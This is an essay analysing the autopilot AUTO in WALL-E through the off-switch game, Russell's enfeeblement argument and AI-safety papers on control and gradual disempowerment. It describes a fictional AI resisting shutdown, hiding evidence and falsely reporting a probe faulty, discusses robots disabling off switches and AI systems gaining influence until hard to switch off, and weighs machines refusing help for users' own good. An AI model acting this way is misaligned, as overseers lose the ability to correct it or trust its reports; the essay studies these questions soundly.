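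If AUTO refuses, the result is 0. If it flies home on its own judgement, the average result is 100p − 100(1 − p). If it lets the Captain decide, a good return goes ahead unless he wrongly rejects it, and a bad return goes ahead only if he wrongly accepts it, so the average result is 100p(1 − e) − 100(1 − p)e, or 100(p − e). Letting him decide is therefore better than refusing when e is smaller than p, and better than flying home without asking him when e is smaller than 1 − p.

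| AUTO's estimate that return is good (p) | AUTO refuses | AUTO returns on its own judgement | Captain decides, wrong 5% of the time | Captain decides, wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −98 | −4 | −19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 45 | 30 |
| 90% | 0 | 80 | 85 | 70 |

Before EVE comes back, an estimate of 1 per cent might be reasonable, since hundreds of probes have found nothing. AUTO should then let the Captain decide only if he is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, so it would be sensible to refuse a captain who wanted to go home on a whim. If the plant raises the estimate to 90 per cent, letting the Captain decide is better than refusing as long as he is wrong less than 90 per cent of the time. Even a coin toss would meet that standard, since it is wrong only half the time. An uncertain AUTO would therefore have no good reason to lock him up.

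By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, a plant could raise AUTO's probability that Earth is fit to live on from 1 to 90 per cent only if it were 891 times as likely to turn up on a habitable Earth as on an uninhabitable one. Weaker evidence would leave AUTO somewhere in between, and at 50 per cent it should still let any captain who does better than chance decide. But if AUTO starts from a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by 891 is still zero. In the arithmetic, calling the plant "irrelevant" amounts to starting from zero. With p at zero, letting the Captain decide is worth −100e, so any chance of his making a mistake counts against asking him.

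Equal stakes are the least realistic part of the illustration. A bad landing could kill everyone, while another year in space would do little harm. If a bad return were worth −1,000 instead of −100, and AUTO were 90 per cent sure the return would go well, flying home on its own judgement would be worth −10. AUTO should not do that, but it should still let the Captain decide if he is wrong less than about 47 per cent of the time. The model also leaves out the option of sending more probes, which a careful crew would probably do first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit a similar gap in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out more, and then make the decision itself.

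At 90 per cent with equal stakes, AUTO should prefer the Captain's decision to its own only if he is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. This is a much stricter condition than the one for preferring his decision to refusal, and his belief that farmers grow pizza is a reason to doubt that he meets it. If AUTO estimated his error rate at 20 per cent, it would do better to fly everyone home without asking. The passengers might be glad to return, but they would have no more say in it than they had in staying.

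Weaker human judgement therefore weakens the case for deference, whatever the machine's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not understand a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The argument would not apply, they add, to an adult with a physical disability. Likewise, on the Axiom, the Captain's physical weakness does not affect e, but his ignorance of Earth and of his own ship does. If each captain understands less than the one before, the kind of decline Russell warned of, a machine that follows this reasoning has less reason to consult each new captain.

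The model treats the error rate as fixed because its players meet only once, but the Captain's error rate can change. His evening of looking things up probably lowers it, and so does ordering AUTO to tell him why the ship cannot go home. If the autopilot had consulted its captains for 700 years, they would probably have been better captains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* ends by proposing to study a repeated version of the game, which could in principle account for this kind of improvement.

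### The manual switch

AUTO has an off switch, high up on the column that joins the wheel to the ceiling, with two settings, autopilot and manual. Nobody mentions it before the last fight. The Captain spends part of the night shouting "mutiny" and ramming his chair into the lift door. When he finally sees the switch, with AUTO's taser sparking in front of his face, he smirks as if he has only just realised what it is for. He flicks it to manual and tells AUTO that it is "relieved of duty", and AUTO stops at once.

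The switch works, but it is hard to use. The person using it must know that it exists or notice it in time, get within arm's reach of a machine that can tilt the ship and electrocute him, and reach a panel that is hard to get to from a hover chair. AUTO also comes down to the cabin only because the Captain tricks it. Once the switch puts the ship under manual control, somebody has to steer. The Captain levels the deck, and the holo-detector then plots the course for Earth. Without the holo-detector, which was part of the old plan, he would have had to plot the course himself on a starship that no human had flown for centuries.

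The Captain is also lucky that the switch still works. A113 gave AUTO control of everything, and a machine with a fixed objective has good reason to disable anything that could stop it. *A festive muse* points out that AUTO never did so in all that time, and never gave the steward robots standing orders to carry on in its absence. The post calls this a naive solution that happens to succeed in a children's film. AUTO fights hard once the Captain attacks it, so it is not indifferent to being switched off, but it seems never to have planned for it. That fits the yearly probes, and suggests that AUTO follows orders closely but doesn't look far ahead. A more capable planner with the same orders would have disabled the switch long before the Captain tried to use it.

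### Rules for AI models in 2026

AI companies have begun to write down what their systems should do when an instruction no longer fits the circumstances. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions do not address. An instruction is ordinarily the clearest sign of what someone values, but it is not the same as the value itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want.

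An AUTO built this way would have tried to work out what the executive wanted. If he wanted to keep people from dying on a poisoned planet, the plant is highly relevant. But his remark that staying in space would be easier suggests a less creditable wish to be rid of a problem the company had failed to solve. Intentions can sometimes be read in more than one way, and a machine that picks the reading it prefers could do as much harm as one that takes every word literally.

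OpenAI's revised Model Spec is meant to prevent two failures. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the relevant passages in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not fully anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The model should point out overlooked consequences and help people reconsider, then leave the decision to them. Under a new section, it should also support being corrected or shut down, and say when it disagrees. AUTO did the opposite when it hid the plant and reported that the probe was faulty.

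OpenAI also has a chain of command, in which the company sets limits, developers work within them, and users work within the developers' limits. This somewhat resembles the executive, the autopilot's makers and the Captain. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec applies the same approach to OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec itself, so a model would also have to read an order from the top in light of its purpose. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. A conflict between a company's old order and a captain's new one would be a hard case. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the revised Spec, according to the Chinese-language report 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

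Microsoft addressed shutdown more directly in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. The company intends the 37-page draft to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

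In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it expects to gain from the human's judgement, so its reason to defer gets weaker as that judgement gets worse. A flat rule to accept shutdown does not depend on how highly the machine rates the person at the switch. It would protect a captain whom AUTO thought foolish, but it would also let a foolish captain stop AUTO when AUTO was right. Under such a rule, the Captain could have turned AUTO off from his chair, without a fight, on the evening he decided to go home. He would then have had to run the ship himself, though he had needed AUTO's help to open a book earlier that day.

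## What argument does Stuart Russell draw from the film?

Russell uses *WALL-E* to illustrate how people whose machines serve them well could gradually lose the ability to manage without them. The film's passengers would have had this problem even if AUTO had given way to the Captain at once, because they would still have been lying in their hover chairs and none of them could have run the ship. Most of *Human Compatible* is about a different problem, keeping control of machines that are more capable than people. Russell proposes machines like the one in the off-switch game, which is unsure what people want and therefore lets them decide. In the last chapter, *Problem Solved?*, he supposes that the proposal works and asks what could still go wrong. He discusses regulation, then criminals who would ignore it, and then the loss of ability, on pages 254 to 256, where he mentions *WALL-E* in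 a single sentence.

### The Machine that stops

Russell starts with "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story by the English novelist E. M. Forster in which an intelligent Machine meets every human need. As people rely on it more, they understand less about how it works. Engineering turns into a set of ritual phrases, which cannot stop the Machine from slowly breaking down. The main character, Kuno, sees what is happening but has no power to prevent it. In the passage Russell quotes, Kuno complains that the Machine "has paralysed our bodies and our wills" and that people "cannot make it do our will now".

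Russell admires Forster's foresight about the internet, video calls, tablets, online lectures, widespread obesity and people who avoid meeting face to face. Much of that list also describes life on the Axiom. Forster also explains how people get into this state, which *WALL-E* does not. They depend on the Machine, so they stop learning how it works, which makes them depend on it more. The Captain's status report looks like one of Forster's rituals, but the film doesn't explain how it became one.

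Forster's Machine fails, while the Axiom has run for 700 years. Kuno says of the Machine, "if it could work without us, it would let us die," but the Axiom works without its passengers and still looks after them.

The harm in Forster's story is that people who cannot repair the machine that keeps them alive will die when it breaks. That is a reason to train some engineers as a precaution, but it has little force aboard a ship that never breaks down. If the passengers in WALL-E have lost something, they lack it even while everything works.

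Russell goes from the failing Machine to the endless cruise within a page without remarking on the difference. A reader frightened by the breakdown may carry that fear over to the cruise, where it is misplaced because the machines Russell has in mind would probably be better at maintenance than people are. So he needs a separate reason to object to the cruise, and the one he gives is that people would lose their autonomy.

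### A trillion years of lessons

On page 255 Russell writes that more than 100 billion people have lived on Earth and have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Until now, civilisation could continue only by being taught afresh to every generation. Paper can store knowledge, he adds, but the knowledge has no effect until it reaches somebody's mind. The manual that the Captain could not open is a good example.

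Unlike paper, machines can apply the knowledge they hold. Russell thinks they will increasingly be able to run civilisation by themselves, leaving people with no practical reason to pass it on to their children. Once that reason is gone, he writes, the process will be very hard to reverse. The trillion years of learning would in a real sense be lost, and people would become passengers on a cruise ship run by machines, "exactly as envisaged in the film WALL-E".

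Russell's trillion person-years measure past effort, not what is now at risk. Most of those years went into teaching each new generation the same things, such as how to talk or grow food. If the chain of teaching broke, people would have to teach only one generation to restore it. At ten years each, eight billion people would need 80 billion person-years, or 8 per cent of Russell's figure. That is still an enormous effort, though humanity already makes a similar one every generation.

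Russell gives only one sentence to the claim that the loss would be hard to reverse, and it is the least supported part of his argument. A machine that knows enough to run a civilisation could presumably teach people to do the same, so the knowledge would not disappear. On the Axiom, the Captain can find out what a farm is just by asking the computer.

There are better reasons to expect trouble. People who have never run anything may not want to start, may not know what to ask, and would have no way to check whether the machine was teaching them correctly. Beginners learn many jobs by doing them badly under supervision, and few people would let a beginner practice on a power grid that a machine already ran well. These problems suggest that recovery would be slow. They are far from showing that people would never recover, but a recovery that took several generations would be bad enough to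 justify Russell's warning.

### Machines that say no

Russell expects an objection from what he calls a good consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. If too much automation has such bad results, the objection goes, well-designed machines would never let it happen. Russell agrees that they might try to prevent it. They may well understand that people value autonomy and competence, and "say no," insisting that humans keep responsibility for their own well-being.

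In Russell's account, a machine whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences can still refuse a request, because he uses "preference" in an unusually broad sense. In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), he explains that it means a person's ranking of all possible futures, with everything that matters in them. Someone who asks a machine to do their sums may also prefer a future in which they can still do sums. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, and that a properly designed machine would therefore sometimes decline to help.

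This sounds like a solution in the interview, but Russell is less confident in the book, because "we myopic, lazy humans may disagree" with the machine and overrule it.

Overruling the machines could do more damage than Russell describes. His machines learn people's preferences from their behavior, so each time someone overrides a machine's refusal to help, it gets a little evidence that this person prefers the help. If millions of people do this every day, the evidence accumulates and the machines refuse less often. The deference that makes such a machine safe also makes it likely to give in. A machine that kept refusing despite people's orders would protect their skills better, but it would also be more like AUTO.

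A machine could instead treat some overrides as mistakes. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that people are short-sighted and weak-willed, and often don't do what they know they ought to do. A machine must allow for this when it works out what they want. His example was Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, since he played losing moves.

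Lee Sedol's mistake is easy to spot. For other cases, Russell proposes a principle of minimal rationality, that people will generally make the right choice when it is obvious. If someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, they prefer the money. But the choices that lead to enfeeblement are rarely obvious. Letting a machine plan today's route has almost no downside, and nobody gets to choose directly between a life in which they can find their own way and one in which they can't. Russell makes a similar point in the same interview, saying that people only ever consider a few options, within commitments they have already made. So a machine would have the least evidence of what people prefer in the cases where a refusal would do the most good.

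Commercial pressure also discourages refusals. In the fuller transcript of his interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell says that a company is under pressure not to change a social media algorithm that earns it a lot of money, even if the algorithm does harm. An assistant that sent its users away to practise would lose its company money, because many of them would switch to a more obliging one.

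### The commons

Russell also describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everybody ends up worse off. Years of hard study may seem pointless to any one person if machines already have the skills. But if everyone thinks that way, he writes, the human race loses its autonomy.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a million people live together, and learning takes each of them 10 units of effort. Each person who learns adds 20 units to the common good, spread evenly among them all, so each person's share is 0.00002 units.

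| People who learn | Each learner ends up with | Each non-learner ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | (none) |
| 999,999 | 9.99998 | 19.99998 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 50,000 | −9 | 1 |
| 0 | (none) | 0 |

If they all learn, each person gains 10. But anyone who gives up learning saves 10 and loses only 0.00002, however many of the others learn. Self-interested people therefore all stop learning, and no one gains anything.

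At present most learning also pays the learner. Suppose learning a skill costs 10 and brings an extra 15 in wages. The learner ends up 5 ahead, before counting any common benefit, so everybody learns. Everybody still learns if machines push the extra wage down to 11, but nobody does if they push it down to 9. Real people differ in how hard they find learning and how much they enjoy it, so a real decline would be smoother. Even so, the rewards for skill could shrink for years with little change in how much people learned until quite late.

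The 20 needs explaining, because one more human accountant adds nothing to output if machines already do all the work well. In Forster's world, the benefit would be people who could make repairs. On the Axiom, it would be people who could question a 700-year-old order before a plant turned up. Russell's own answer is autonomy, which people hold partly in common, since a population can't direct its machines if hardly anyone understands them.

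But providing that may not take a million people. If 10,000 well-trained people could watch over the machines for everyone else, another learner would add very little, and the steady 20 per learner would be wrong. Society would then only need to train and pay a profession, as countries do with judges and air traffic controllers. The other 990,000 people would have to trust that profession, which would hold a great deal of power. Russell seems to want more than this, because he told 80,000 Hours that he feared a future in which the "vast majority of individuals" have little autonomy, awareness, knowledge or learning.

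Russell discusses laziness and the commons in one paragraph, though they are different problems. The people in the example calculate correctly and are neither lazy nor short-sighted, so a law would be enough to help them. If the government took 11 from everyone and paid 11 to each person who learned, each person would be about 1 better off by learning. All of them would learn and end up with 10. Clear-sighted people would vote for this, since 10 is better than nothing, but short-sighted people might vote against it. Tax-funded compulsory schooling already works along these lines. Russell concludes that the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical". That conclusion depends on people being short-sighted, because clear-sighted people could solve the commons problem with taxes.

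### Would curiosity be enough?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, wasn't convinced that people would go on supervising machines or that they would stop learning. He expected an almost complete handover within a couple of generations because the benefits would be so large. According to his introduction to the episode, if AI gave everyone the living standard of an American at the 90th percentile, world output would grow nearly tenfold, a gain worth about $13,500 trillion at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. But he thought people would still learn about the world out of curiosity, as many already learn things that are no use in their jobs, and that AI systems might make the lessons extremely entertaining.

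Russell replied that nobody can say how curious people are apart from the circumstances they live in. He gave the example of children raised by wolves, who do not speak, write poetry or try to learn physics. He thought scientific curiosity emerged over thousands of years of culture. Schools give grades and committees give Nobel prizes mostly because competence has been useful. He thought the whole system might decay very rapidly when competence stops being useful, unless people take steps to prevent it.

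The wolf children are a poor comparison. They grow up without language, teachers or human company, so they show that curiosity needs a culture, but not whether it also needs a practical purpose. People raised in a culture who do not have to earn a living, such as heirs and the retired, would be closer to what Wiblin had in mind. Some of them study hard and some do not. Russell could fairly answer that they learned their habits in a society that still needed skilled people. Nobody has yet seen a society that doesn't need them, so his prediction of rapid decay is a guess.

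A stronger objection to Wiblin is that the subjects people enjoy studying are not the ones that most need study. Far more people would study dinosaurs for pleasure than sewage treatment. The Captain spends an evening on research but never gets as far as the ship's controls. In the illustration, if 5 per cent of people enjoy learning enough to do it anyway, everybody gets 1 instead of 20, and even that depends on those people enjoying something useful.

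Wiblin tried again, saying that as AI systems proved themselves, people would have less to add and could stop going to school and throw parties or do whatever they found most fulfilling. Russell answered that what people find fulfilling also depends on their culture. He mentioned *Never Let Me Go*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about clones who are raised to supply organs and accept their fate. If people can adapt to that, they can certainly adapt to life on a cruise ship. By the same reasoning, they could adapt to a culture that prized skills nobody needed, which is what Russell hopes for. He also admitted that he was not a professional thinker in this area and had no solution to the enfeeblement problem.

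Earlier in the conversation, Russell was more relaxed about machines running things. He was looking for science fiction with a good future in it, and discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where artificial Minds manage a civilisation and it isn't clear that the humans have any real power. He said that "might be fine" if people could trust the machines completely. This is hard to reconcile with treating the loss of human control as a disaster in itself. When he uses "disaster", alongside nuclear war and climate change, he is talking about a human race that has lost its purpose. So he probably objects to the cruise more because of what the passengers have become than because AUTO is steering.

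### Shoelaces and Sparta

The remedy in *Problem Solved?* is a cultural movement that would turn people's ideals towards autonomy and ability and away from self-indulgence and dependency. Russell compares it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. He says it would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale" and radical changes in how society works. He adds that people might need superintelligent machines to help shape the solution and find the right balance for each person.

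Sparta is an awkward model because its citizens' discipline had a practical use, and Russell expects such uses to disappear. The citizens do resemble people whose machines do all the work, since enslaved helots grew their food and left them free to spend their lives training. But they trained partly to suppress the helots.

One objection to the remedy is that it is paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. This applies more to machines that withhold help than to a movement that only tries to persuade people, because people can ignore persuasion. Russell defends the general idea by comparing it with bringing up a child. Parents have to keep adjusting the balance between doing everything for a child and leaving the child alone, and at a certain stage the child realises that the parent could tie the child's shoelaces but is choosing not to.

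Russell then asks whether machines will treat the human race like a child forever. He suspects not, partly because "children cannot switch their parents off". But parents' refusals work in large part because children can't do this. A child who could swap his parents for more obliging ones would take much longer to learn to tie his shoes. Parents also refuse so that the child can one day manage without them, whereas people would never outgrow machines that were better at everything. And if a machine refused to tie the laces of an adult whose hands don't work well, it would make that person less independent.

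The adult's own wishes are a better justification. Someone could tell an assistant in advance to make them try first, much as people hire a strict coach, and the refusal would then carry out their own decision. This fits Russell's other comment to Wiblin that AI systems could help people notice when their behavior differs from their preferences, and then change it. The arrangement would work well for people who already want to stay capable, but it wouldn't help people who never ask for it or children whose parents never thought of it.

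Engineering preferences is harder to defend, and Russell himself makes much of the case against it. On page 252, four pages before the end of his book, he predicts rules against software that consistently manipulates preferences. In the interview with the World Economic Forum, he warns that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences could change them until they were already satisfied, and says that nobody should want AI systems to do that. But in the closing pages of his book, superintelligent machines help to change what people want.

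Russell could reply that one change makes people easier to please and the other makes them more capable, but he doesn't think anyone has a reliable way to tell good changes from bad ones. He says that even reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, and that people don't want to "remain newborn babies forever". University and travel usually improve people, while brainwashing and cults harm them, and he asks moral philosophers to help with the cases in between. Asking the people who have changed doesn't settle it, because a user radicalised by social media believes his new opinions are right, and someone brought up in Russell's new Sparta would presumably approve of it too.

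In Russell's favour, every culture shapes people's preferences. If machines remove the need for skill, people will want different things, and companies that sell convenience will encourage the change. The Axiom's nanny robot is already engineering the toddlers' preferences. This is a good reason for people who value competence to argue for it openly and teach it in schools, but it does not justify a worldwide programme designed by machines far cleverer than anyone who might object. A movement that people could criticise and leave would be more like education than a cult, but it would also be weaker. Russell presumably mentions superintelligent help because he fears that ordinary persuasion would fail.

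### From learning to work

Russell's later statements are more about work than about the chain of learning. In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks. He was the first computer scientist chosen to give them, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from his own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In the opening lecture, he said that general-purpose AI could bring a golden age with a respectable standard of living for everyone, according to the summary in World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*.

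When he discussed that golden age in the interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell asked listeners to imagine that every person on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He concluded that nobody would keep their job. He then cited the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that people freed from want would face the permanent problem of how to live wisely and well. Russell said that people have until now had to get out of bed or starve, but that in future they will have a choice. He hoped they would not "just choose to stay in bed".

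Russell's suggestions about work mostly address people's loss of purpose, rather than their loss of the ability to run a civilisation. These losses can occur separately, since someone without a job may go on studying engineering for years, while someone with a job may forget how to do anything their software does for them. Russell expects people to have an advantage over machines in personal roles because they know what it is like to lose a parent or be jilted. He told 80,000 Hours that society pays babysitters $6 an hour and orthopaedic surgeons far more because it has spent a trillion dollars on research into mending broken legs and almost nothing on research into raising happy children. He wanted decades of research and educational reform to correct this.

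This is an attractive idea, and it would give people something difficult and useful to learn. But it would not ensure that people retain the trillion years of other knowledge, so even if the Axiom's passengers were all excellent therapists, they would still need AUTO to fly the ship.

*WALL-E* came up again in December 2025, when Russell appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to Podcasts Distilled's summary of the episode, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he discussed the danger that a world without work would become a "WALL-E world" of passive consumption unless society found new roles for people. The two-hour conversation was mainly about extinction and regulation. In Black Country Radio's chapter list, the sections on a world where no one has to work and on entertaining ourselves all day last about six minutes in total.

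In the same interview he criticised universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as an admission of failure. According to another summary, Spoken Goods' *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), his reason was that it accepts a system where 99 per cent of people have no economic role. He was objecting to the conditions that would make the payment necessary, and the payment itself need not make anyone less capable. In the illustration of the commons, a basic income of 50 would go to learners and non-learners alike, so it would not change the choice between learning and not learning. Whether people learned would still depend on what else rewarded them for it.

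Spoken Goods also reports a new version of the shoelace argument, in which an AI that realised total comfort was making people stagnate might choose to step back, as parents do when they let children become independent. This goes further than refusing a single request, and it would be harder for a lazy user to get round. It would also be risky if the machines stepped back after people had forgotten how to manage without them, because those people would be in much the same position as Forster's characters when the Machine breaks down.

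Russell's remedy needs time. In 2020 he asked for decades of preparation for a big problem that might arrive in 30 years. By the 2025 interview, the heads of AI companies were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2035, according to Spoken Goods. To show how slowly education changes, Russell pointed out that Oxford took 125 years from the first proposal to approve geography as a subject. Habits outside universities can change much faster, as they did when smartphones spread, but smartphones made life easier, while Russell's movement would have to persuade people to do things the hard way. On those forecasts, it would have to start with children who are already at school.

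## How did other AI safety writers take up the film, and what do they mean by enfeeblement?

The fear that people will slide into comfortable dependence on machines is older than *WALL-E*. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes several versions of it. One comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, which *The Washington Post* printed in 1995. Kaczynski expected people to drift into relying on machines until "turning them off would amount to suicide", without people deliberately giving up power or machines deliberately taking it. Another quotation describes people who have become "TV-watching, video-game-playing blobs", which would fit the Axiom's passengers well.

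Russell compared life with AI to the film in 2019, eleven years after its release, and others may have done so before him. Within months of his book, the comparison appeared in the technology press. The second article in TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020), a series on existential threats from AI, is about "Wall-E syndrome". It calls the syndrome "not a real thing" and describes it as the fear of a future in which machines attend to every need and people live more like herded cows than free humans.

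### Enfeeblement as a measurable decline

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (June 2020), treats enfeeblement as a separate type of risk. Its discussion of enfeeblement does not use the film. This may be because Critch and Krueger worry, as they go on to explain, that people will take AI safety work less seriously than they should if it reminds them of exciting stories about the future.

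ARCHES is about human extinction, and it links enfeeblement to extinction indirectly. Enfeeblement is one of four social conditions that make fatal mistakes more likely, along with races between AI developers, the economic displacement of people, and poor discussion of the danger itself. If people and institutions get worse at making decisions, they may mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from more capable generations. They might also release an AI system without recognising how powerful it is, or that its goals conflict with theirs. The definition of enfeeblement includes bodily weakness, but this argument barely depends on it.

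Critch and Krueger call enfeeblement a serious risk to the value of human society as it now exists. But they set aside "suboptimal futures", in which humans survive without flourishing, partly to avoid a debate about what makes a future suboptimal. Humans have survived aboard the Axiom for 700 years, so given ARCHES's focus on extinction, the main concern would be that they might not cope with the next emergency.

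As a remedy, ARCHES proposes tracking people's attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, social skills and physical health with widely accepted measures, so that somebody would notice the start of a general decline. Critch and Krueger add that much of the existing research on the internet and other media is observational. Such a study may find that heavy screen users have shorter attention spans, but it cannot easily show whether screens shortened them or restless people use screens more, so it gives a government little basis for action.

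General tests would miss some of what Russell fears. A population could keep its literacy and working memory while nobody knew how to run a power grid. To catch that, someone would have to decide which skills matter, test people on them without the machines, and read the results. In the film, the captains' portraits show 700 years of decline, but the Captain first looks at them properly during his quarrel with AUTO.

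Enfeeblement comes up again in ARCHES as a side effect of progress. Much AI safety research tries to get one AI system to serve one person well. Critch and Krueger note that if this research succeeds, consumers may hand over so many mental and physical tasks that their abilities waste away. Russell had the same worry about his own proposal.

### Convenience and competition

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) name the film in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers that lists enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards, along with weaponised AI, deception and power-seeking. One sentence in the main text describes how know-how erodes as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends on machines completely, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E". An appendix discusses all eight hazards further. Hendrycks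 and Mazeika count a risk as existential if it could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. This covers more than extinction, so a cruise like the one in the film could qualify if nobody aboard could ever end it.

That sentence jumps from losing know-how to losing self-government. A country can govern itself even if only trained specialists understand its machines. Losing know-how threatens self-government only when the experts lose it too, or when no one can still tell whether the experts, human or machine, are doing a good job.

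Elsewhere in the guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. They mean the formula as a way to organise one's thoughts, and it is of little use for calculation. It suggests another reason to care about lost skill, because enfeeblement would plausibly lower the ability to cope and so raise the risk from every other hazard. Taken literally, the formula implies that people who are half as able to recover from a power failure face twice the risk from it. ARCHES makes a similar argument.

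In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that people might hand over control even if they would rather keep it, because any company or country that holds back loses to rivals that don't. In his scenario, companies start by using AI for jobs like writing emails. Human overseers check the results carefully, but after months or years without a correction, the companies drop the checks for efficiency. They then give the AI systems vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire.

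Hendrycks argues that competition also selects among AI systems. Natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions. He expects selection to favour systems that gain influence at people's expense, whether or not anyone designed them to. Some would become so entangled with power grids or financial systems that switching them off would be difficult.

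The people in this scenario may be as capable as ever, but they can't stop without falling behind their rivals, so it doesn't depend on enfeeblement. The Axiom in *WALL-E* would be a poor illustration because Buy n Large had already taken over every part of life before the ship left, and AUTO has no rival to keep up with.

A longer survey of catastrophic AI risks, which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues in the same year, connects the film to economic competition. In its scenario, companies replace workers with AI to keep up with their rivals, and the unemployed come to rely on AI for their basic needs. As society's problems grow more complex, people give up more functions for convenience, and relying on AI even more becomes the only practical way to cope. With little reason to learn, they lose their understanding of how civilisation works. They end up, without any violent coup, much like the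 people in *WALL-E*, neither flourishing nor in effective control.

The survey doesn't separate two causes, convenience and competition, that need different remedies. Someone who uses a machine for convenience can decide to stop, though they may not want to. But a firm that uses one to stay in business can't stop unless its competitors do too, which would take a law or an agreement.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts more weight on convenience. It adds that people may lose the ability to recognise bad advice from a machine, as well as the skills the machine has taken over. Without that ability, they would find the decline hard to notice. It also describes two losses that the other texts barely mention. People may withdraw from each other into relationships with AI systems designed for immediate satisfaction. When organisations automate decisions about loans, jobs or medical treatment, applicants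 lose the official who might have used some judgement on their behalf.

The part of *The AI Risk Spectrum* about withdrawal comes closer than anything in the other texts to what Stanton said his film was about. But it mentions *WALL-E* only when discussing handing tasks to machines, where it says the film "somewhat represents" the outcome.

### Four kinds of loss

Between them, these writers use the word "enfeeblement", or the picture of the passengers, for at least four kinds of loss.

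| What people lose | Where the argument depends on it | A scene that would illustrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily strength | Nowhere, though ARCHES includes it in the definition | John lies on his back and cannot get up |
| Know-how and judgement | Russell's book; ARCHES; Hendrycks and Mazeika; *The AI Risk Spectrum* | The Captain takes "Manuel" for a name and orders the book to speak |
| Control over institutions | Hendrycks and Mazeika; Hendrycks, without the word; the 2023 survey | AUTO locks the Captain in his quarters |
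| Purpose | Russell's later interviews; the 2023 survey, in passing | A passenger wants to do "something" but cannot think what |

Each of these can happen without the others. A prisoner may be strong and well educated but have no control over anything. An heir may own a company without understanding what it makes. A retired surgeon may keep her skill and her vote but miss having a purpose. Exercise would help only with the first row of the table, and training mostly with the second.

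The Axiom's passengers have lost all four. A writer can therefore find a scene in the film to match almost any argument about people and machines, so anyone who mentions *WALL-E* has to explain which loss they mean.

Other writers have picked out different losses. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World* (2022), a case study of the film, begins with passengers who cannot get back into their chairs after a fall and concludes that over-reliance on technology could end human life. The film is weak support for that conclusion, since its humans have survived aboard the ship for 700 years. Mind Matters (2023), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, treats the passengers' mental decline as more important than their physical decline. Its main objections are that AI chooses their meals, hairstyles and clothes, and that they all respond together when a screen suggests something new.

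### Losing influence without losing ability

Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It argues that steady progress in AI would be enough to cause this loss, even if no AI system ever sought power. Most accounts of losing control to AI instead involve a sudden jump in its abilities or a coordinated betrayal.

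They start with why institutions serve people as well as they do. Economies, states and cultures have so far needed people to take part in them, which has given those who run them a reason to care how people fare. That reason weakens once machines can do the work better or more cheaply, because an economy can then grow and a state can function while most people contribute nothing. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented.

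For example, suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 40, so it will probably negotiate. Now suppose AI systems do most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 10 of the 100. The government loses only 5 from the same strike, and it can wait for the strikers to give up. The strikers are as fit and skilled as before, but the government depends much less on their taxes.

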